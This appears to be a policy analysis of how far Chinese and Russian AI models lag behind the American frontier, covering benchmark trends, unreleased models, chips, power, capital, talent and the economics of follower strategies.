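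scaling01 tried to estimate the forward-looking gap for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. From Anthropic's figures, the blogger put it at about 161 points on the ECI. Extending the trend of the best Chinese models gives a match in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos. Extending the separate trends of Moonshot and Z.ai gives late December 2026, or a little under nine months. These are one blogger's extrapolations from a handful of models, and the uncertainty runs to several months either way. They do show why "five months behind" and "nine months from catching up" can describe the same two countries.

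### Models that the developers keep back

Every public estimate compares models that people outside the company can test. If the leader has better models that it has not released, the real gap is larger than the measured one. Epoch AI gives this as a reason its estimate of the gap between open and closed models is probably too low.

Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. The public could first use a model with a similar ECI score on 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. At that point, publicly available models were therefore roughly two months behind what Anthropic had in-house. The gap may be larger in some areas. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% of the available points on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2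 scored 21%.

The delay has probably grown since then. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest of these can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did that, Chinese developers could match every public American model while falling further behind the unreleased ones.

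Something like this may already have affected the summer 2026 figures. No public American model scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the ECI between June and mid-August, although the trend of the previous two years would have added about two and a half points. Kimi K3 came out during this pause. scaling01 suspects that American laboratories were holding back because the legal position of powerful models was uncertain, which is plausible given Washington's order to Anthropic that June. But the shortfall was within the normal scatter around the trend, so it may have been chance.

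Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, so adding the American release delay to the public gap would probably overstate their lag. However, they have a strong commercial reason to release models quickly, since each release wins them users and attention. The evidence doesn't support a precise estimate, but the true lag seems unlikely to be shorter than the public gap of five to eight months.

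### Russia

The evidence on Russia's lag is mostly statements by people who run or promote its AI industry. Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, told the bank's technology conference on 24 September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones "by all estimates", according to Life.ru and the radio station Govorit Moskva. He did not name the estimates. He also said he feared the lag would persist, because winning now depends on running many experiments at once, which takes a lot of computing power.

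Anton Frolov, who leads generative AI at Sberbank, told the state broadcaster's news service Vesti on 9 October that Russia was about six months behind the Chinese models and "probably" about 12 months behind the top American ones. He blamed limited access to advanced chips but also saw some benefit in being behind. The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, was more optimistic. On 26 November the news agency Prime reported his ministry's estimate that Russia was six to eight months behind the leading models, and his view that Russian models meet the market's expectations for basic functions.

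Frolov's two figures are consistent with each other. Six months before he spoke, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's list was GLM-5.1, with 150.9 points. The American frontier had reached about that level with GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. A Russian model equal to GLM-5.1 would therefore have been 12 months behind the Americans when he spoke, which matches his figure. Shadaev's figure is consistent with Frolov's only if Shadaev was comparing Russia with China. If he meant the American models, Russia would be about level with China, and both Sberbank executives say it isn't.

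The figures can be consistent and still be wrong. Sberbank sells GigaChat, so it has a reason to understate the lag. It also wants more chips, which gives it a reason to admit to a lag and blame it on hardware. Because these motives conflict, it is hard to guess whether the estimate is too high or too low.

Outsiders could test the claim, because Sberbank has published the weights of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra and anyone with enough chips can run it. If Sberbank's best model was six months behind China in October 2026, it should score about 151 on the ECI. But Epoch AI's list of scores to August 2026 includes no GigaChat or Yandex models, and CAISI's comparisons cover only American and Chinese ones. Developers' own figures made V4 Pro look six months closer to the frontier than CAISI's tests did. If Russian estimates are based on similar figures, the lag behind the United States could easily be well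 over a year.

These numbers cover only Russian-made models, not the Chinese models that Russians can download. The lag of Russian-made models matters most where the state insists on a domestic product or where Russia wants to be able to build models itself.

Few people in the Russian industry expect it to catch up soon. At an information-security conference on 29 September, Yandex's director of AI development, Alexander Krainov, agreed with Gref that building AI in Russia was very difficult under present conditions, according to the business radio station BFM. BFM also reported that participants expected the gap to widen for lack of computing power. The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. The American frontier gained about six ECI points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and has gained about 14 a year since, so a 12-month lag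 is now more than twice as large in points as it was before.

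## What it takes to compete at the frontier

Sberbank's executives blame Russia's lag mainly on a shortage of computing power. Chips, data centres and electricity determine how much computing power a country has, and a developer also needs capital, skilled people and data. The United States leads in most of these inputs, China is well ahead in electricity, and Russia comes last in nearly all of them.

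| Input | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the main AI chip company, 2026 | Nvidia: 23 million H100-equivalents | Huawei: 0.88 million | No advanced AI chips |
| A leading AI site, 2026 | Colossus 2: 1.11 million H100-equivalents | Horinger: 81,000 | National target for 2030: 1,000 or 15,000 |
| Data-centre capacity, all uses | 53.7 GW | 31.9 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Electricity generated | 4.4 trillion kWh (2025) | 10.6 trillion kWh (2025) | About 1.2 trillion kWh (2024) |
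| Capital, 2025 | $285.9 billion of private AI investment | $12.4 billion of private AI investment | About $2 billion of AI sales to business and government |
| People, 2022 | 42% of top AI researchers work there | 28% of top AI researchers work there | About 100,000 IT workers left |
| Data: share of web pages in the main language | Over 40% | About 5% | About 6% |

Nvidia sells its chips around the world, so its total overstates American supply. The Russian entries for capital and people are rough substitutes that measure something different from the American and Chinese entries.

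### Chips and the sites that hold them

In training, thousands of chips work on one job and constantly exchange intermediate results. Slow links between chips delay the whole job, so developers put as many chips as they can in one place. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

By mid-2026 the record-holding data center was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which SpaceXAI owns and shares with Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), it has computing power equal to 1.11 million H100s, 946 megawatts of electrical capacity for its computers, and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has since passed it in electrical capacity, with 1,037 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

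China's sites are far smaller. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in the country. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power each building could use, and Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the campus held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equal to 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2. The estimate could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000, but even the high figure is only 13% of Colossus 2. Horinger may not be China's largest site, since Epoch AI's list of record sites puts Alibaba's Zhangbei campus at about 130,000.

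Computing power also costs more at Horinger than at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's power at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $32,000 at Colossus 2, and each H100-equivalent uses two and a half times as much electricity.

China's industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops of "intelligent computing" nationwide at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, and wants 9,800 by 2030, according to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*. If the ministry counts at 16-bit precision, as Chinese statistics usually do, the June total equals about 2.2 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is older but uses the same method for China and the United States.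 In its dataset of 500 machines, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance and China 15%.

The world's stock of computing capacity is growing so fast that a country must expand quickly just to keep its share. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. China's official total grew about 2.8-fold in the year to June. Reaching the target of 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030 would take growth of only about 40% a year, so either the target is very cautious or the ministry expects chips to stay scarce.

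### Why China is short of chips

AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor to deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. China makes very little HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips. Each Ascend chip is also much less powerful, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million and not enough to fill Colossus 2.

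Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000 of those 1.5 million chips. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest need foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

American export controls explain much of this shortage. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory. Because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, lacks the best lithography machines, it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

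Many of Huawei's 910C chips reportedly contain silicon made by TSMC. For the 910C's successor, the Ascend 950, Huawei relies much more on SMIC, and it cut the area of each processor die by about 40%. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because too many of the larger dies would be defective if SMIC made them. The 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, down from about three quarters for the 910C, but it recovers some of the loss by calculating at lower precision.

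The shortage is partly Beijing's choice, because it has discouraged companies from using American chips that Washington would let them buy. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, argues that Washington should not allow these sales. It calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is plausible, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, and three million of them would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. CFR also writes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that a 13-fold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

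DeepSeek's plans give an idea of how much computing power Chinese chips can supply. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and it would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, the equivalent of another Horinger. TechNode reported in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

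Training on Chinese chips is harder than inference. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Still, the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If those chips were as fast as the 910C, they would equal 38,000 H100s, which is enough for a large training run but far fewer than American developers now have.

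### The November 2026 rule

Chinese developers have got round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that Washington and the American laboratories moved that month against all three outside sources that Chinese developers relied on: rented chips, smuggled chips and the outputs of American models.

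The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses the rented chips entirely. That is consistent with the recent six-month gap between Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. If Moonshot released a model every 12 months instead of every six, and each came as close to the frontier as before, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, which would add about three months to its average lag. The lag would probably grow more than that, because a developer with fewer chips is also likely to be further behind the frontier at each release.

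Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, estimates that the gap between Chinese models and their competitors could be up to nine months. The effect may be smaller for China as a whole than for Moonshot, because another Chinese company's release can take the place of Moonshot's. The rule requires licences rather than banning the trade outright, so its effect depends heavily on how many licences Washington grants and how well it can see who is renting what.

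### Electricity

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. At seven cents a kilowatt-hour, powering Colossus 2's computers would cost roughly $580 million a year, while writing off the hardware and buildings over four years would cost about $9 billion a year. How soon a new site can get a power connection matters more than the price of electricity.

In the United States this can take years. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years, and that waiting times for critical grid parts have doubled in three years. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected American data centres to be 44 gigawatts short of power between 2025 and 2028, according to The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. OpenAI warns of an "electron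 gap" with China, though it also wants faster permits for its own sites. Companies are already working round the grid. SpaceXAI powered Colossus 2 quickly by installing gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Power is probably the physical input that most limits how fast the United States can expand, but so far it hasn't stopped the size of the largest site from doubling every seven months.

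China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, and it plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030. Partly for this reason, Elon Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power. Abundant power makes it easier for China to run inefficient chips, but fulfilling Musk's prediction would require many more chips than China can now make. Matching Colossus 2 with Horinger's hardware would take about 2.3 gigawatts, or 0.2% of China's annual electricity. It would also take nearly 1.5 million 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 in total by March 2026.

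### Russia's one exaflop

The size of Russia's target, 1 exaflop by 2030, depends on whether the planners count at the 16-bit precision common in AI or the 64-bit precision usual in scientific simulation:

- At 16 bits, an H100 does about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. One exaflop is then 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵), or about 1,000 chips.
- At 64 bits, it does 6.7 × 10¹³, according to slides from the 2024 Russian Supercomputing Days conference. One exaflop is then 10¹⁸ ÷ (6.7 × 10¹³), or about 15,000 chips.

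The strategy's starting figure of 0.073 exaflops appears to refer to 64-bit calculations. It nearly matches the combined speed, 0.0737 exaflops, of the seven Russian machines included in 2022 in the TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by a 64-bit test.

Even on this more ambitious reading, the target for the whole country is 1.3% of what Colossus 2 already has. At 16 bits, it is 0.1%. Single machines outside Russia have also passed the target at 64 bits. SINP MSU (2026), the nuclear physics institute of Moscow State University, lists a Chinese supercomputer at 2.2 exaflops and an American one at 1.8. Russia's tenth-ranked supercomputer has a peak speed of 3.5 petaflops, according to HSE University, which owns it.

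Russia may have more AI chips than its official figures suggest. Customs data show that imports of Intel and AMD processors fell from 537,000 in 2023 to 37,000 in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%*. But these are general-purpose processors, and Russian importers dispute the figures. TrendForce, a market research firm, quotes one who said that processors often don't appear on delivery documents. It also cites a Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia. That model holds eight AI chips, so the shipments could have contained nearly 8,900. If they were all H100s, this one smuggling route brought in about 0.6 exaflops at 64 bits, which is more than half the target for 2030 but less than 1% of Colossus 2.

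Under an earlier and much bolder Russian plan, a group called Trusted Infrastructure wanted supercomputers with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs*. A few such machines would have met the national target several years early, but smuggling that many chips is slow and hard to hide, and smuggled chips come without the manufacturer's support.

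Buying from China has not worked either. Gref travelled there in May 2026 to negotiate for its most modern chips and came back without a deal, according to Charter97's summary of a Reuters report (2026). China may have had none to spare. In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026). CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* describes a severe chip shortage among Russian companies and compares the Chinese alternatives to Nvidia they might use. Domestic production will not help this decade. The Russian industry plans to master 28-nanometre chips by 2030, which the Jamestown Foundation notes is technology from 2011.

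Russia's best remaining option may be to rent computing power abroad. A new decree lets Russian companies use foreign data centres if the security services approve, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Kazakhstan is an obvious candidate. In November its president told Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome there, a month after meeting the head of Nvidia (AsiaOne, *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia*, 2026). The Kazakh company Freedom Holding is building a $2 billion AI centre with Nvidia's B300 chips. At Colossus 2's cost per chip, that sum would buy about 60,000 H100-equivalents, four times Russia's national target at 64-bit precision. But the chips are American, and the November rule shows that Washington is willing to control who uses chips in third countries.

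At AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference, Putin said on 26 November that shortages of electricity, weak grids and complex components were holding the industry back. Power is a small obstacle to the official target, as 15,000 H100s need only about 21 megawatts. The war may be a bigger one, because the large sites that are efficient for training are also good targets. In October, Ukrainian drones struck Sberbank and Yandex data centres that made up about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, and full repairs could take six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex permanently lost 3% of the affected cloud customer data.

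### Capital

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This ratio overstates the gap because the figures mostly track investors' money going into private companies. They leave out government funds, which matter much more in China, and what companies like Alibaba and Huawei spend from their own revenue. Hart reports that the Chinese plan for computing infrastructure includes $532 billion of investment over five years, or about $106 billion a year.

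The Stanford figures also omit the American tech giants' own spending, which is larger still. Epoch AI puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, most of it by American companies. Compared with the Chinese plan, that suggests an overall ratio somewhere under ten to one. American funding also has limits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. From then on, they need to borrow or draw on reserves to keep up the pace, so the build-out depends increasingly on lenders' confidence that AI will be profitable.

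Russia spends far less on AI. An executive at MWS AI, part of the telecoms group MTS, forecast that businesses and government would spend about 170 billion roubles ($2 billion) on AI in 2025, 70% of it on hardware, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). At that rate, Russia would need about 25 years to pay for one Colossus 2. The same article also cites an estimate of 1.9 trillion roubles for the Russian AI market in 2024, which must use a much broader definition because it is 11 times as large.

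### People and data

Skilled people decide which experiments to run, and they keep a training run going when some of its many thousands of chips fail. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top fifth, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, where the share had been 11% three years earlier. Nearly half of the whole top fifth had earned their first degree in China. The United States therefore depends on foreigners for much of its advantage in talent, and it would lose some of that advantage if more of them stayed in their home countries or returned to them.

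In December 2022, Russia's digital minister, Shadaev, estimated that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year, roughly a tenth of the IT workforce. Few were AI researchers, but the departures included some of the people best able to build a large AI business. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, gives the example of the Yandex founder Arkady Volozh, who set up Nebius, a Dutch company that now has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power.

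Kiselev blames Russia's institutions more than sanctions. Weak property rights and courts discourage people from building companies that the state or its allies could seize, and research spending as a share of GDP has barely changed since 2010. These problems explain why Russia lagged before the sanctions. But Kiselev goes too far in arguing that countries where a small circle holds all the power are bound to stagnate technologically. China is such a country, and it has several of the world's best AI developers.

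Data for pre-training is the easiest input to get. Much of it comes from the open web, where anyone can collect pages in any language. English accounts for over 40% of pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use, compared with about 6% for Russian and 5% for Chinese. Chinese developers have done well despite their language's small share, so Russian's small share can't be what holds Russia back. It would matter if the Kremlin insisted on models trained only on Russian datasets, which the state oil company Rosneft has called technically impossible, according to Charter97. Examples written by experts and records of how people use a model are scarcer, and the companies with the most money and users get more of both.

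### The price of entry

A company or state would need far more than the price of one training run to compete at the frontier today. A rough estimate based on Colossus 2, with its capital cost spread over four years and electricity added, is about $8,600 a year for each H100-equivalent, or one dollar an hour. A customer renting chips would pay more, because the owner wants a profit.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
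|---|---|---|
| One final training run | 200,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days | $0.5 billion |
| Experiments and failed runs, per year | Five to ten times the final run | $2.4–4.7 billion |
| Staff, per year | 1,000 people at $1 million each | $1 billion |
| Total per year | One final run a year, before serving customers | About $4–6 billion |

Experiments are the largest expense and the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a small part of this went to the final training runs of models it released. Most of the money went to experiments to find out what works. Followers can copy the results and skip many of the experiments that frontier developers have to run.

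To do all this computing on its own site, the entrant would need 330,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents, which would initially cost $11–19 billion. The same capacity would cost $26–48 billion with Huawei's chips at Horinger's cost. Serving the public costs extra. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, at a dollar an hour each, cost about $15 billion a year for research and customers together. A state that wanted a model only for its ministries and army could spend much less on inference.

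The true figures could easily be half or double these. Keeping up is also getting more expensive. Epoch AI expects the largest site in early 2028, Meta's Hyperion, to have more than three times the computing power of Colossus 2.

Both American and Chinese companies can find this kind of money, but China would struggle to find enough chips. Russia is short of both money and chips. Its whole AI hardware market is worth about $1.4 billion a year, so an end to sanctions would not by itself make it a frontier competitor. Before 2022, Russian companies could buy Nvidia's best chips and still built only seven machines large enough for the TOP500. For the smaller models that Russia now trains, chips seem to be the main limit, since Sberbank and Yandex could afford more than they can get.

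### Can efficient methods replace chips?

DeepSeek's R1 persuaded many people that clever engineering could make up for a lack of chips. Some Russians hope it can. Stanislav Yezhov of the software company Astra told Kommersant in 2025 that Russia's focus on optimising algorithms could become a competitive strength.

Following the leaders has some merit as a strategy. Chinese models are only five to eight months behind American ones, although China has a small fraction of America's computing power. The cost of reaching any given level of ability also falls quickly, so a country with few chips can soon build models that only the leader could build before.

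Efficiency multiplies the value of chips. If *C* is a developer's computing power and *e* is the efficiency of its methods, its effective computing power is *C* × *e*. When two developers use the same methods, the one with 14 times the chips has 14 times the effective computing power. To match it, the smaller developer would need methods 14 times as efficient and would have to keep them secret. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, which American developers can use on far more chips.

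Chinese success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it depended on computing power and American models as well as methods. DeepSeek trained V4 at least partly on Nvidia chips, other developers rented or smuggled such chips, and some trained on the outputs of American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on K3 largely because Moonshot used much more computing power for post-training.

How developers react to losing chips is a better test of whether efficient methods can replace them. Moonshot expects its releases to slow by half without rented chips, and Sberbank's Gref went to China for more. If efficient methods were a substitute, Moonshot would not expect that slowdown and Gref would have had little reason to go. Both companies gain from persuading others that they need chips, but they are also spending money and effort to get them. Efficient methods seem to let a country follow the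 leader with far fewer chips, but not overtake it.

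## The follower strategy and the argument for it

A country that can follow the leaders but not overtake them has to decide how much to spend on trying. It could let others pay to develop frontier AI and concentrate on using what they produce. Some Russian bankers and officials now defend a strategy close to this, and economists have studied similar choices about older technologies since the 1950s.

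### What counts as a follower strategy

A follower strategy is a deliberate choice to let others pay for frontier advances and to gain by adopting them. The country accepts that it will be behind and puts the money and people it saves into using the technology. People often confuse this with other things:

- **Catching up** means closing the gap. A country that is catching up may copy just as much, but it treats its lag as a problem to solve. A follower strategy can succeed even if the lag never shrinks.
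- **Leapfrogging** means overtaking the leader by moving to a newer approach before the leader does. This takes an original and risky bet, which is the kind of expense a follower wants to avoid.
- **Theft** is one way to get technology, and leaders can steal too. KCSI, the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence in London, describes Russia's approach to AI as "steal, adapt, deploy", but one of its main examples is a Russian hacking unit that used a Chinese model anyone could download. Better security can prevent theft, but it does nothing about published weights.
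- **Sovereign AI** is about how much of its technology a country controls, which is a separate question from how advanced that technology is.

Followers differ in how much of their AI they build. A fast follower trains its own models soon after the leader has shown what is possible. An adopter mainly adapts and deploys others' models or methods. If the leaders stopped sharing, a fast follower could continue at a slower pace, while an adopter would be left with the last version it had downloaded.

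Adopting a model costs far less than building one. Maxim Bolotskikh, a Russian industry expert quoted by bne IntelliNews in 2025, said that more Russian companies were adapting open models because this was often cheaper and faster. He added that the work requires strong AI skills, which some large companies lack.

These labels fit particular activities better than whole firms or countries. DeepSeek is a fast follower in ability, since its models match American ones some months later, but it leads in some methods. In 2024 it introduced multi-head latent attention, a design that reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. Followers with few chips have a strong reason to invent such methods.

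Sberbank is harder to classify. It trains GigaChat itself, so it is more than an adopter, but GigaChat 3, published in November 2025, used DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, Sberbank would still have that design but would have to find the next improvement itself. It is doubtful that Sberbank is a "fast" follower, since its own executive puts it about a year behind the top American models. The business scholar Marvin Lieberman, in the encyclopedia article *First mover advantage*, separates fast followers from late ones, and "late follower" probably suits Sberbank better.

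A firm can be an adopter while its country is a leader. Lang and colleagues note that the US firm Apple, for example, works with Alibaba to provide its AI features in China and with OpenAI in other markets. Similarly, the one base model that Yandex has trained from scratch does not make Russia a fast follower, since many other Russian developers adapt Qwen or Llama.

### The economics of coming late

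The best-known account of the benefits of coming late is *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962), by the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who wrote much of his work about Russia. He argued that latecomers industrialised differently from the leaders, and often faster, contrary to Marx's idea that backward countries would follow the same path as advanced ones. Lin (2016) explains in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages* that latecomers could borrow from a large backlog of inventions and met no resistance from users of older machines.

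Latecomers also lacked things that Britain had when it industrialised, such as capital and skilled workers. Gerschenkron argued that other institutions could take their place. Fishlow (2003), in a review essay on the book, describes how large banks supplied the capital in Germany, while in Russia, which was further behind, the state itself had to supply it. The Kremlin's use of state-controlled Sberbank to build AI follows a similar pattern. But Gerschenkron's latecomers borrowed technology to catch up, so his work supports copying much more than it supports being content with second or third place.

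The argument also draws mainly on successes, as Fishlow points out. Lin's figures for income per person show how rare such successes were. Between 1950 and 2008, South Korea rose from 9% of the American level to 63%, and Taiwan from 10% to 67%. Yet more than 80% of countries remained at or below half the American level, and Russia slipped from 34% in 1990 to 29% in 2008. Income depends on much besides technology, but nearly all these countries could have borrowed from the same backlog, so being able to copy was not enough.

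Business researchers have asked a similar question about companies. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, list four benefits of entering a market late. A latecomer can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, and it knows more about which technology works and what customers want. It may also get a new chance to enter when the technology changes, or profit from the pioneer's reluctance to adapt.

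Knowing what works is especially valuable in AI, where experiments cost more than final training runs. In September 2024, OpenAI showed with o1 that training a model to reason at length before answering improved its answers. DeepSeek's R1 nearly matched o1's performance four months later.

Lieberman also names four features of a market that can protect a pioneer, and says it needs at least one of them to keep its advantage. AI has all four to some degree:

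| What protects a pioneer | How far it applies to AI |
|---|---|
| Technology it can keep to itself | Weakly where developers publish weights and methods, more strongly for closed and unreleased models |
| Scarce resources it can secure first | Strongly for advanced chips and the memory they need |
| Costs of switching to a rival | Often low for models, high for chips, because most code written for Nvidia's software needs rewriting for Huawei's |
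| Network effects, where each user makes a product more useful to others | Moderately, since developers build tools around the most popular models and chips |

Lieberman thinks securing resources first seldom gives a large advantage in practice. AI chips may be an exception, because the United States uses export controls to keep rivals from buying them.

He also warns that a pioneer may succeed because it is skilled and would have done well whenever it entered. Likewise, China's results as a follower may owe more to its engineers, industry and huge home market than to its decision to follow. Russia has much less of all three, so it can't expect a similar strategy to work as well.

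### Why some countries can free-ride, but not all

Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2017), in *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World*, give the idea a mathematical form. Let *N* be the level of the world's best technology and *Nⱼ* the level in country *j*. In the main version of their model, the country's technology grows at the rate

gⱼ × (N / Nⱼ)^φ

Here *gⱼ* is the country's own rate of innovation, which depends on how strongly it rewards success. The positive exponent φ sets how much the country benefits from being behind.

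For the leader, *N* / *Nⱼ* equals 1, so its technology grows at its own rate of innovation, *g*ₗ. For a follower the fraction is larger than 1, because there are more ideas at the frontier that it has not yet used. A country that innovates less than the leader falls behind until this boost makes up for its weaker effort. From then on it grows as fast as the leader and stays at a fixed fraction of the leader's level:

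Nⱼ / N = (gⱼ / gₗ)^(1/φ)

Suppose φ is 1 and the follower innovates at half the leader's rate. The follower settles at 50% of the leader's technology level, and its lag is the time the leader takes to double that level. If the follower then raises its effort by a tenth, it rises to 55% but grows no faster in the long run. If the leader raises its effort by a tenth, every country's long-run growth rises by a tenth. Acemoglu and colleagues call the follower's contribution a "level effect" and the leader's a "growth effect".

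This gives followers a reason to innovate more slowly. In the model, faster innovation requires large rewards for entrepreneurs who succeed and little protection for those who fail. The leader accepts this inequality because the future growth rate depends on it. Followers can choose more equality and insurance. They end up poorer than the leader, but their citizens may be better off overall.

Countries can't all follow, however, because following works only as long as another country has good reasons to lead. If the leader relaxed too, the frontier would advance more slowly, and growth would fall everywhere. Leading would then be worth the cost for some country, so a situation in which everyone follows is not stable.

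Two assumptions limit what we can learn from the model about the rivalry in AI. The leader cannot withhold its technology, and each country cares only about its own citizens' consumption, so no country is worse off when a rival gets stronger. Even under these assumptions, which favor the follower, a follower never gains on the leader unless it innovates more. A follower that produces no successful innovations falls behind without limit, because in the model each country has to do the work of absorbing foreign ideas itself.

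### Who makes the case in AI

Frolov, Sberbank's head of generative AI, came close to defending a follower strategy in his October 2026 interview with Vesti. He said that beating others "in a vacuum" was not the task, and that Russia should solve its own problems. He mentioned the needs of Russian business, knowledge of Russian regulations, and the country's languages, including minority ones.

Vesti also paraphrases him as saying that the lag lets Russian developers spend far fewer resources. In the direct quotation, Frolov credits Sberbank's focus on optimisation and says the bank does things 100 times more cheaply. He gives no cost and names no model for comparison, so the figure is hard to assess. Only savings from waiting, rather than from clever engineering, are an argument for following.

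At Sberbank's technology conference in September, Maksim Oreshkin, deputy head of Putin's administration, argued that making models bigger and better runs into limits, and that how people use a model and fit it into a particular setting matters far more, Govorit Moskva reported. The claim about limits is doubtful, because the American frontier has advanced faster since late 2024 than it did before. His point about use could still be right, because a better model helps little if nobody connects it to the records and machines it needs.

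In October, Oreshkin added a commercial argument. According to Life.ru, he said that Russian models take better account of local languages, culture and history than American and Chinese ones, and that Yandex and Sberbank further train models with partners in friendly countries. He offered no test results. If he is right, Russia could follow the leaders in general ability and still sell to countries that they serve badly. But those countries could also adapt a Chinese open model themselves.

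Outside Russia, Lang and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group describe China as a "fast follower" in frontier models that is rapidly adopting AI across its economy. They write that AI is "no longer something countries compete for, but something they compete with". KCSI similarly argues that in spying and cyber attacks, effective use matters more than technological leadership. Its examples show that Russian intelligence services use foreign AI a lot, but not that Russia gains more from AI than its opponents do.

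### Strategy or necessity

A country that fails to keep up can easily call its lag a strategy afterward. One way to tell whether it chose to lag is to ask what it would do if the obstacle disappeared. Sberbank has already tried to get more chips, and with enough of them it would surely train larger models.

The Kremlin has not adopted a pure follower strategy either. On 26 November 2026, Putin said Russia was betting on sovereign foundation models and would keep developing them, according to the news agency Prime. RT reported that he also said Russia must itself control their safety, quality and behaviour, and Izvestia reported that he proposed updating the national AI strategy to run to 2036.

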